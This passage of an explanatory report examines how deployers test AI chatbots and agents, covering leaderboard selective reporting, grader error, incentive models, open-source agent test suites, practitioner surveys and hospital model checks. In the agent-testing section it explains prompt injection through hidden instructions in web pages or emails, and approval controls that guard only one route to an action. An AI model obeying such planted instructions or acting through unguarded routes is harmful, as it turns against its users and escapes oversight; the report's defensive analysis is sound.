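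Teams also try different versions of a product, and the versions tend to share mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that picking the best of 27 related models inflates a result as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike the models are. If the pharmacy's ten tries were equivalent to four independent ones, its chance of a pass would fall from 89% to 59%, still almost three times the chance on a single run.

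*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it. Most of the published scores were above the same model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer could produce that pattern without intending to, by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

### The Leaderboard Illusion study

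The best-known measurement of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking on which model developers compete. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies the unreleased models belonged to. Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main ranking in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the ranking for models that read images. Google had tested 10. Companies could see the scores and publish only the version they preferred. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then released a version that took second place.

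To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The size of Meta's gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which ran the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also points out that the identical copies' error ranges overlap, so the 17-point gap between them was ordinary noise.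 That is a good reason not to read much into the gap, but a company that publishes its best score is choosing among results with this kind of noise. Most of Singh's team worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. Their count of private versions is stronger evidence than their estimate of the benefit.

The advantage came partly from luck and partly from tailoring. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's current policy, still allows companies to test several private versions. Arena marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

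Collecting fresh votes is a good remedy, and a deployer can copy it. If the pharmacy retested its luckiest version on 60 new questions, the chance of a pass would drop back to 20%. But Arena has a steady supply of visitors and publishes the new score whether or not the company likes it. The pharmacy would have to write the new questions itself and accept the result even if the version failed.

### A grader that misses failures

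Suppose the chatbot fails in 5% of conversations and the pharmacy's AI grader catches 70% of those failures. The measured failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%, so in 100,000 conversations the pharmacy would count 3,500 failures instead of 5,000.

False alarms raise the measured failure rate. If the grader also rejects 2% of good responses, the measured rate becomes 5.4%, slightly above the true rate. A team that checked only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect that the grader still misses three failures in ten.

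Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard correction. Written for failures, it is

true failure rate = (measured rate − a) / (c − a),

where c is the share of failures that the grader catches and a is the share of good responses that it rejects. With the numbers above, (5.4 − 2) / (70 − 2) gives back 5%. The difficulty is finding c, because somebody has to collect responses known to be bad and see how many the grader catches. If a pharmacist supplied 20 bad answers and the grader caught 14, the best estimate of c would be 70%, but anything from 46% to 88% would be plausible. With no false alarms, a measured rate of 3.5% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 4% to almost 8%, before allowing for the small number of test cases. The correction fails completely with a grader that flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One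 in Five* (2026), where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Grading errors also make the other problems worse. The chatbot that fails 9% of the time has a 20% chance of passing on the first run with a perfect grader, but a 47% chance with a grader that misses 30% of failures.

### Designing a test to win approval

All these choices are more worrying when somebody else relies on the result. Suppose the chain wants a health insurer to recommend the chatbot to its members. The insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is safe, and will recommend it if that chance reaches 50%. The insurer would therefore decline without a test, and would recommend the chatbot 30% of the time with a perfect one.

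*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that the chain can do better without lying. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to conduct and must report the full result to a judge, but the numbers are the same. The chain's best test passes every safe chatbot and each unsafe one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 such chatbots, the 30 safe ones pass and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A chatbot that passes therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, and the insurer approves it. The chain wins approval 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect test.

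The insurer knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly, but it gains nothing from the test. If it had rejected all 100 chatbots, it would have been right about 70 of them. With the chain's test, it rightly approves 30 and rightly rejects 40, so it is still right about 70.

The pharmacy's pass mark can produce much of this effect. Suppose a safe chatbot fails 1% of questions and an unsafe one fails 9%. The safe chatbot will then pass nearly every time at any of these pass marks.

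| Correct answers needed out of 60 | Chance that an unsafe chatbot passes | Chance that a chatbot is safe if it passes | How often the chain wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 20% | 68% | 44% |
| 56 | 36% | 54% | 55% |
| 55 | 54% | 44% | Never, because the insurer no longer trusts a pass |

A chain that wants approval would choose 56. The insurer could respond by demanding more certainty, such as at least a 90% chance that a chatbot is safe. The chain's best possible test would then win approval just 33% of the time and pass only one in 21 unsafe chatbots. The insurer could also choose the test itself. In the related model in *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), the party that relies on the result picks the most informative test available. An outside tester helps less if the chain selects and pays that tester, a problem that a field experiment on auditors' pay has examined.

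Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the insurer knows which test the chain chose and that the chain reports the result truthfully. They consider this realistic for clinical trials, where researchers must register the design in advance. It is less realistic for a custom evaluation that the insurer never sees. They also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational audience would serve the chain better, so secrecy helps it only if the insurer is too trusting. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a party that secretly runs a test several times and reveals only the best result. If the insurer suspects that the chain ran its 57-out-of-60 test ten times, a pass should raise its estimate that the chatbot is safe from 30% to only 32%, and it should decline. An insurer that assumes the chain ran the test only once would put the chance at 68%.

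### When inspections and fines deter false declarations

A chain could also simply lie about its score. In the standard economic model of enforcement, a company that cares only about money lies when it gains more than it expects to lose. If G is the gain, q the chance of being caught and F the full cost of being caught, lying doesn't pay when

q × F > G.

Suppose launching now instead of fixing the chatbot first would earn the chain an extra €100,000, and getting caught would cost it €2 million. The chance of detection, q, then has to exceed 5% to deter the chain. If the authorities inspect one product in 50 and detect half of the false declarations they inspect, q is 1% and the expected cost is only €20,000. Inspecting more than one product in ten would deter the chain, as would a penalty above €10 million. The AI Act's €15 million maximum would be enough if authorities imposed it in full,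 but it applies mainly to high-risk systems, and a shop chatbot probably isn't one.

Better records are often cheaper than more inspections. If the chain had to keep a record of every run of its suite, an inspector would be more likely to find the nine failures behind one pass. Doubling the share of lies that inspectors detect has the same effect on q as doubling the number of inspections. Raising fines works only up to a point, because a small company can't pay more than it owns.

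False declarations also hurt honest companies. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that may have been dictated by an interested party, when readers can't tell which ones were. Suppose the pharmacy's test were perfect, but some unsafe chains reported a pass anyway. The insurer should keep approving chatbots that report a pass as long as no more than 3/7 of unsafe chains lie. Above that share, it should reject everyone, including the chains with genuine passes.

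But fines for lying do little to deter easy tests. A chain that writes 60 questions about opening hours and truthfully reports a score of 99% has made no false statement, so q is close to zero no matter how often inspectors visit. Deterrence works only if the law also specifies what the test must cover, or if the chain has to pay for the harm its chatbot causes. Penalties that depend on what a company knew can even discourage testing, because a chain that never tests its chatbot on crushed tablets has no bad result to hide.

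### Whether sceptical buyers force disclosure

The argument that buyers can solve much of this without a regulator goes back to 1981 work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom on sellers who can keep quiet but can't lie. Suppose four chains score 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% on the same test. If all of them keep quiet, the insurer assumes each scored the average, 91%, so the two best chains do better by publishing. The insurer then assumes the other two average 85%, so the chain with 90% publishes too. The insurer can then work out that the one silent chain is the worst.

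The argument holds only if publishing is cheap, the insurer notices when a chain doesn't publish and draws the right conclusion, and the insurer knows that the chains have results to publish. If half of all chains have never run the test, the insurer can't distinguish them from a chain that scored 80% and withheld its result, so it will treat that chain as if it had scored about 89%.

The insurer must also be able to check and compare the claims. A score of 95% on one chain's own questions isn't comparable with 90% on another's. Model developers' record on making results checkable is discouraging. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had published results. Outside parties supplied on average 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and developers supplied 0.0%.

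Even when every condition holds, sceptical buyers can only get companies to disclose the results of tests the companies chose to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that allowing the chain to conceal its result doesn't change the outcome of their model, provided that the insurer knows which test the chain ran and can verify whatever it discloses. The chain that set its pass mark at 56 would publish its passes, the insurer would approve the chatbots that passed, and 46% of those would be unsafe. To do better, the insurer would have to insist on a harder test.

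## What is in the test suites of open-source AI agents

Few deployers publish their test suites, so outsiders can't easily check how common these problems are. Open-source projects are an exception, because their developers usually publish the tests along with the code. Two research teams have studied such tests for AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies individual tests by what they check. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) records which kinds of test each project has.

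Open-source agents are not representative of the products that deployers sell. Almost half of the 157 projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed help people write software, and only 9% serve a particular field. A pharmacy's chatbot would rarely appear among them. Companies can also keep tests outside the public code. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is one of the projects, and if its public files lacked some kind of test, OpenAI might still have run one privately.

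### A sample of 759 tests

Hasan and colleagues separated frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, from applications, which people build with them. Deployers mostly write applications. In June 2025 the team searched GitHub for frameworks and kept 39 popular ones that were written in Python and had at least one test file. They then found 7,397 projects that used one of these frameworks. After removing copies, one-person projects, short-lived experiments and projects with little activity, they had 1,144 left, of which 439 had at least two test files.

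The last step removed 705 projects, or 62% of those still eligible. Some may keep their tests under file names the search didn't cover, but many probably have few or no tests. The results describe projects that do test, so they probably give too favourable a picture of agent projects in general.

The frameworks contained 15,964 test functions and the applications 110,891. A test function is a short program that sets up a situation, runs one part of the software and checks the outcome. The team classified a random sample by hand, with 377 functions from the frameworks and 382 from the applications. Two researchers independently labelled the first 15%. They largely agreed on which techniques a test used, but only moderately on which part of the agent it tested (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A third researcher settled the disagreements,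 and one author then labelled the rest.

Ten applications contained about 70% of all the application tests. Since the team sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, those ten should also make up about 70% of the sample. The results for applications therefore mainly describe ten large projects.

### Where the testing effort goes

The team sorted the tests by 13 parts of an agent. For each part, the table below gives an example of a test that the pharmacy might write if its chatbot could also place orders. The first four parts had the most tests in both frameworks and applications.

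| Part of the agent | Name in the study | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data handling | Resource artifacts | The lookup tool returns the right prescription for an order number |
| Workflows | Coordination artifacts | The agent checks the stock before it places an order |
| Outputs and logs | Observable property | The log records every order |
| Limits, security and settings | Constitutive entity | A customer who hasn't logged in can't see any prescriptions |
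| Planning by the model | Plan body | Asked to "sort out my inhaler", the model decides to check the prescription first |
| Prompts | Trigger | After a change of wording in its instructions, the agent still sends overdose cases to emergency services |
| Background information | Context | A question about ibuprofen brings up the ibuprofen leaflet |
| Memory | Belief base | The agent remembers an allergy that the customer mentioned earlier |
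| Messages | Communicative action | A question for the pharmacist reaches the pharmacist |
| Links to outside services | Boundary artifacts | The agent copes when the courier's system is down |
| Catalogue of tools | Registry | The agent can find a newly added tool |
| Roles | Role | The sales agent doesn't use the pharmacist's tools |
| Teams of agents | Groups | Two agents don't both order the same refill |

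Tools and data handling accounted for 29.7% of tests in frameworks and 39.2% in applications. The four most tested parts accounted for 65% and 75.6%, respectively. Hasan and colleagues summarise this as over 70% of testing effort going to deterministic parts, which should always give the same output for the same input. The model's planning received 4.8% of tests in frameworks and 5.0% in applications, and prompts received about 1% in each. In older machine-learning projects, typically 24% to 30% of tests were of the model.

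Frameworks and applications concentrated their tests on the same parts and gave planning similarly little attention, so a deployer can't assume that the framework's developers have already tested how the model behaves. Choosing a popular framework wouldn't help much either. The ten most popular frameworks differed significantly from the rest in only one of the testing techniques compared, and that technique checks whether the software called a stand-in component correctly.

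These percentages probably understate how much developers test model behaviour. Tests of the text an agent produces count under "outputs and logs", and tests of its safety filters count under "limits, security and settings", so neither adds to the 5% for planning. One test function can also run hundreds of questions, while a simple tool may need a dozen functions to test it. Hasan and colleagues looked only at functions in Python files with names that begin with "test_", so a spreadsheet of 500 questions that a developer runs through the agent before each release would not count. They studied testing, which checks that software works as intended and keeps working when the code changes, and they distinguish it from evaluation, which measures qualities such as accuracy, bias and safety.

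### Tests that never run the model

About a fifth to a quarter of the tests replaced some component with a stand-in. This is standard practice in software engineering because it makes tests fast, inexpensive and repeatable. In one example that Hasan and colleagues reproduce, a test of a personal-data filter replaces the detection service with a stand-in programmed to report an email address and a phone number, then checks that the agent blocks the message. This is a reasonable way to test whether the agent acts on the detector's output, but the test would still pass if the real detector missed every phone number.

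Stand-ins also hide changes in the model. Hasan and colleagues describe an imaginary home assistant that turns on the lights when its owner says it is too dark to read. After an unannounced update to the model, the assistant sometimes only asks whether the owner would like a lamp on. A test that replaces the model with a scripted stand-in would still pass, because it never runs the updated model.

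Testing the real model usually calls for an AI grader, such as the one in the open-source tool DeepEval. In one test from the sample, an agent retrieves material from a CV to match a job advertisement. The test passes if the grader gives the response at least 0.7 for naming the right company and no other. None of the framework tests used DeepEval, and only 1.1% of the application tests did. That is about four tests, so even if they were sampled independently, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7%. A simpler technique is to set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, at or near zero. Fewer than 1% of tests did this. The team suggests cost, unfamiliarity and a habit of expecting repeatable results as reasons.

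The near absence of tests for prompts is the most worrying result for deployers, because they often write the prompt themselves and can change it in seconds. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub projects and found that developers mentioned only 21.9% of them in the notes that accompany each change to the code. Some of the prompt changes introduced logical inconsistencies. If the pharmacy's team worked this way and its chatbot began giving worse advice, the team could struggle to find the edit responsible.

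### Tests of what an agent is allowed to do

Dai and colleagues looked more broadly, selecting 157 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) as of May 2026. Each project had to connect to an AI model and let it act, such as by running commands, editing files or using a browser. Reviewers examined the code, documentation, settings and tests, and recorded how the agent can act, what limits its actions, what tests exist, and how an ordinary action could lead to a harmful one. They had to cite something in the project's files for every label.

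| Kind of test | Projects that have it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) | OpenHands, a coding agent, checks that it clears away old workspaces |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) | Browser Use, a web-browsing agent, checks that it can't open forbidden sites |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack exercises | 78 (49.7%) | Google's Gemini CLI checks whether the agent chooses the expected series of tools |
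| Prompt-injection, jailbreak and similar adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) | Hermes Agent includes injection tests for its scheduled tools |

A project can appear in several rows. The results fit those of Hasan and colleagues better than they seem to, because a project with 1,000 conventional tests and one evaluation counts fully towards the 49.7%, even though the evaluation is only about a thousandth of its tests. The 49.7% also includes evaluations of whether an agent completes its task, so it is not a measure of safety testing. Alibaba's DeepResearch, for example, has a set of questions that test how well the agent searches.

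Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user. It is an obvious danger for agents that browse the web. Browser Use has tests to check that forbidden sites stay blocked even under a disguised address, and that the agent removes password fields before the model sees a page. But the reviewers found no test of whether a malicious page could take control of the agent. Among projects where they judged such tests necessary, 97.8% had none. That figure would fit 44 of the 45 projects in which they traced a path from untrusted text to an action. The 45 may well be an undercount, since 119 projects let the agent use a browser, which exposes it to pages written by strangers.

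Even the 5.1% may overstate how many projects check whether the model resists an attack. One of the eight, oh-my-claudecode, tests that its software puts fixed instructions at the top of each prompt, keeps the parts of the prompt in order and rejects suspicious file names. These precautions are useful, but a project can test all of them without giving the model any malicious text.

The reviewers recorded only whether tests existed. They didn't run the tests or check whether they would catch a real fault, so experiments are still needed to establish whether suites with wider coverage find more faults. The team also used AI summaries to help find relevant files and didn't measure how often reviewers agreed on a label. The difference between 87% and 5% is too large for labelling errors to explain easily, but another team might well have found safety tests in, say, 55% or 65% of projects.

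### When a control covers only one route

Suppose the pharmacy's agent asks customers to confirm before it cancels an order on the website. The same cancel function may also serve the phone app, an overnight job that clears old orders and an add-on from the courier company. If the developer built the confirmation step into the web page, the agent can cancel orders through the other three routes without asking anyone. A test that cancels an order on the website will still pass.

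Dai and colleagues identified this as a widespread risk. In 152 of the 157 projects, the agent had several routes to similar powers. In 123, an action that the software checks when a person is present could also happen another way, such as in automatic mode. Codex, for instance, can run commands in several modes, so a reviewer would need to check that the same restrictions apply to each command in every mode.

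Of the 152 projects with overlapping routes, 142 require some form of approval or authorisation. But this count shows only that a control exists somewhere in the project, not how many projects have an unguarded route. The team describes its findings as situations to review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. One of the clearer cases is HexStrike AI, a security tool with a route that let someone run commands on the host computer without logging in. The reviewers found no sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a command can damage. About 30% of the projects that can run commands had no sandbox, and 36% of those that handle passwords or access keys had no specific protection for them.

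The team recommends attaching each control to the action it protects rather than to one route to that action. The pharmacy would put the confirmation step inside the cancel function, where every route has to pass through it, and write tests that fail if somebody removes the step. The number of tests can grow quickly, since an agent with five protected actions and four routes has 20 combinations to check. A suite that covers only conversations on the website would miss 15 of them.

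### Checks based on the prompt

Many deployers' products are simpler than these agents and consist mainly of a prompt with a space for the customer's input. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,087 such prompts from a public library run by LangChain, a company that makes tools for AI developers. The prompts cover fields such as finance, health care, customer support and horse racing. The dataset pairs them with 12,623 criteria for checking the responses, typically about five per prompt.

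OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these criteria, not the developers who wrote the prompts. It produced a list for each prompt, then added anything it had missed and removed items that were wrong, redundant or hard to check. The researchers then reviewed the lists for 200 prompts, adding an average of fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removing fewer than 0.2. The dataset therefore shows which checks a model and a few researchers consider appropriate for a prompt, rather than what businesses actually test.

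It still illustrates one popular way of writing tests, which is to derive them from the product's instructions. The criteria fall into six categories drawn from interviews with 51 developers: structured output, multiple choice, length, content, style and avoiding invented statements. There is no separate category for safety. Vir and colleagues count a criterion as good if it is measurable and either appears in the prompt or follows from it. For a prompt that asks for a summary of a financial table, good criteria include listing at most five highlights and keeping a professional tone.

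That rule keeps the checks relevant but limits them to what the prompt's author thought of. If the pharmacy's prompt tells the chatbot to answer briefly, politely and only from the leaflets, the checks will cover length, tone and whether the answer matches a leaflet. They probably won't test what the chatbot tells a customer who wants to crush a slow-release tablet.

Automated tools could spread this limitation. Vir and colleagues trained two small models to write criteria and planned to build them into LangChain's products. They scored each model by how closely its output matched the GPT-4o lists, so a model would generally lose points for suggesting a sensible safety check that was missing from the list.

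### Tests written by specialists

AI safety researchers have written many tests that deployers could borrow. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and sorts them by how well people already understood the risks.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks with predefined tests | 170 (81%) | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
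| Expected risks that people don't yet fully understand | 33 (16%) | Software that keeps altering attack prompts to find new ones that work |
| Problems known from other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 (2%) | A model that performs worse on inputs unlike its training data |
| Unforeseen risks | 2 (1%) | A group of AI agents that start to follow one another like a herd |

So specialists also mostly test for problems they already know about. Such tests are still useful, because fixed questions make it possible to compare products. Lamp makers also test mainly for known dangers, such as electric shock. Covering the known risks would be a considerable improvement for many deployers. Fixed jailbreak tests are common among benchmarks, and Dai and colleagues cite several public benchmarks for attacks on agents that use tools, so a lack of published examples can't explain why only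 eight of their 157 projects had adversarial tests of this kind.

Borrowed tests also have weaknesses. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms. A pharmacy using a benchmark that doesn't make this distinction would have to decide for itself how much worse a wrong dose is than a rude reply. Yu and colleagues also show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in real-world risk once the calculation includes how often users make dangerous requests.

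Most benchmarks also test a model without the product around it. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and 2023. It found that most examined a model's output in isolation, and few studied how people use a system or how it affects society. Almost all dealt with text. Only four covered audio and none covered video, so a deployer with a voice assistant would have found few existing tests to use at the time.

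Coverage was also narrow within individual topics. Of 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content, 23% measured bias through associations between jobs and two genders, partly because researchers reuse existing tests. Researchers wrote Winogender and WinoBias, two of the best-known tests, to study how software works out whom a pronoun refers to, and others later adopted them as general tests of bias. The pharmacy could run both and get excellent scores without learning whether its chatbot refers older customers to a pharmacist less often than younger ones.

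Rauh and colleagues advise anyone reusing a test to find out what its authors designed it for and how the new use differs. That is easier when the authors list what they left out, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in the later review have such a list. A deployer can add one to its own suite with almost no extra work. The list can't include hazards that nobody has thought of, but a buyer would learn from it that the pharmacy's 95% covers only English text conversations on the website, with no questions about combining medicines.

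## How product teams say they test

Public code can't show what a company tests in private, so researchers have also asked the people who build AI products how they check them. The answers come from startups, Microsoft, businesses that run AI agents and US hospitals. Most respondents do some checking, but much of it is someone reading the AI's responses and deciding whether they look right.

### Judging by eye

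Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Most were deployers, whose products included a legal research tool, a voice assistant for cars and software that transcribes clinical conversations. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. The interviewees described ten practices.

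| Practice | People who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying prompts to see what goes wrong |
| User feedback | 17 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons |
| Expert review | 15 | Lawyers check legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | A second model checks answers against the source documents |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" |
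| Choosing metrics | 14 | A single score that managers can follow |
| Building reusable tools | 11 | An internal platform for running tests |
| Agreeing on what to test | 13 | A meeting where staff find they mean different things by quality |
| Documenting methods | 6 | Cards that define each metric |
| Arguing for time and money to test | 10 | Pressing for a role early in the design |

In a vibe check, a developer tries the product and judges the responses by feel. Few of the 12 people who did this could clearly explain their method. One of the more methodical, who worked on a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters and scored the results out of ten in a spreadsheet. Automated testing was also less extensive than the table suggests. Only three people used an AI grader, several consulted public rankings but only to choose a model, and nobody ran a full benchmark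 suite on a finished product.

Only six people described documenting their methods, and without records nobody can check whether a pass mark moved after the results came in.

Microsoft has far more resources than most of these employers, but its teams described similar habits. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 employees and then emailed a survey to 12,878 others. Of those, 332 replied and 182 answered the part about language models. Manual effort was a problem for 76.6%, while 46.5% agreed that teams chose their metrics ad hoc and 36.3% agreed that teams lacked proper ways to evaluate their products or evaluated them inconsistently.

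Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures. They write that Microsoft teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original, 76.6% is a share of respondents, not of effort, and 36.3% is the share who reported lacking such mechanisms. The original figures are therefore consistent with many Microsoft teams having adequate tests.

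Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that businesses already use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the product. Among the survey respondents with deployed systems, 39% had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or human staff, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed.

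Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods. Of these, 23 (74%) relied on people to check the agent's output. The check could be an expert marking sample responses before release or an employee approving each of the agent's proposals in daily use. Approval can limit the harm from a poorly tested agent if the employee notices the errors. But the pharmacy's customers talk to its chatbot directly, so no employee can catch a wrong dose before a customer takes it.

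The youngest companies had the least structured testing. For *AlphaEval* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues surveyed companies connected to a startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026, and 27 of the 50 they invited took part. Seven (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, so they had no standard that a bad response could fail. Nine (33.3%) inspected a small set of sample answers by hand, and only three (11.1%) had a structured test set with an automated way to run it. Because the sample is small, the share of similar companies without criteria could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 46%.

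### Results that nobody acts on

Seventeen of van der Maden's 19 interviewees had trouble turning test results into improvements (the "results-actionability gap"). One reason was vague feedback. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman who found it patronising, which the team hadn't noticed. Her comment was useful, but the team still didn't know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the whole conversation.

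Precise scores can be just as hard to use. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose of ibuprofen. The leaflet may be out of date, the search may have returned the wrong leaflet, the prompt's instruction to keep answers short may have led the model to omit a warning, or the model may have failed to use the text it was given. Each cause needs a different fix, but all four produce the same failed test case. The team could narrow down the cause by giving the model the correct leaflet directly and asking again.

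Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, measuring the effect and writing it down. They also advise teams to list each component's most likely failure before building it, along with a way to detect it and something to adjust. One interviewee already worked from a list of things that must never happen, turned each into a requirement and tied every test to a requirement. Linking tests to requirements makes a failure easier to trace, although the team would still need new questions for the final test.

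Some of the gap comes from how teams respond to bad results, rather than from failing to detect problems. One interviewee asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product if its answers often failed to match the source documents, and nobody replied. The interviewee feared that "potentially we just ignore it if we don't like it". Another described colleagues who heard about problems late in development and released the product anyway. These individual accounts don't show how often this happens, but better test coverage wouldn't remove the danger when a team already knows about the problem. A hard gate, such as IMDA's zero tolerance for some failures, would at least settle in advance how to respond to a bad result.

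### Time, staff and skill

Few young companies employ anyone whose main job is testing. In Lu's survey, developers tested as a side task at 19 of the 27 companies (70.4%). Five companies (18.5%) had dedicated testers, and three (11.1%) depended entirely on user feedback after release. A developer who tests part-time has less time for building features and has to judge their own work. Seventeen companies (63%) had low confidence that a new model or prompt had made their product better.

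Good test cases can be expensive. Pan and colleagues describe teams in regulated fields that had no public data and spent months collecting examples and paying experts to label them. Other teams customised the agent for each client, so a test set for one client didn't fit the next. Verification can also be slow. A team learns within minutes whether a programming agent's code passes its tests, while a mistake by an agent that handles insurance may become apparent only when the insurer loses money or a patient waits longer for approval.

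Teams are also limited by skill. Programmers usually expect conventional software to pass every test, and Nahar's interviewees said their colleagues expected the same of language models. Requiring a 100% pass rate is reasonable for questions about a child's dose of medicine. Requiring it for a whole test suite gives a team a reason to drop difficult questions, and a team learns little about where its product fails from a suite the product always passes. Of the survey respondents, 33.5% had brought in data scientists to write tests. An engineer whose team had no data scientists said they didn't know what was going wrong or how to fix it.

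People can also misjudge how much protection they have. One Microsoft interviewee counted the model's training, the written instructions and the filters as three safeguards. Nahar and colleagues consider only the filters a real safeguard. They also found teams using AI graders for jobs that an ordinary program does more reliably, such as checking computer code for syntax errors.

More money would pay for testers and labelled data, but it wouldn't determine what a good answer is or oblige anyone to act on a bad score. Van der Maden and colleagues heard similar complaints from a five-person startup and a large enterprise, although they didn't compare organisations systematically.

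### Hospitals that test models on their own patients

US hospitals are a rare case where deployers' checks have been counted across a whole sector. Hospitals use models to predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis or miss an appointment. Most buy at least some of these models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. A model that works well on one hospital's patients can do badly on another's, as happened with a widely used sepsis model, so each hospital has reason to test models on its own patients' data.

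The best-known count of hospitals that test their predictive models comes from a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, and about 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals using models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data, and 44% for bias. A bias check might compare how often false alarms occur among patients of different races.

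Some of the 39% of these hospitals not counted as testing for accuracy probably did test at least a few of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief on the same survey, shows that hospitals reported whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models. In 2023, 63% had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy and 44% for bias, so Nong's figures probably use the same cut-off. Including hospitals that had evaluated only some or a few raises the shares to 80% and 73%.

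By 2024, 71% of the hospitals said they had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% said the same for bias. Few said they had checked none, and more didn't know (15% for accuracy and 21% for bias). The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so a "don't know" may mean that another department ran the test, or that nobody kept track.

Resources made a large difference. The table shows the share of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 that ran each check on all or most of their models.

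| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Nong found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to a hospital system or had developed their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Developing and testing a model require similar skills, so a hospital that buys all its models may lack the staff to test them.

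Money and expertise may not explain the whole gap between independent hospitals and the rest. The survey counts tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so one central test can count for every hospital in a group, while independent hospitals have to run their own. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems). Multiplying the figures shows that similar shares of all hospitals in the two groups, about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of those in systems, used predictive AI without confirming that they had checked most of it for accuracy.

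These figures cover predictive models and are weak evidence about chatbots, which hospitals adopted later. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The paper has no figures on local testing.

### How much of this is about safety

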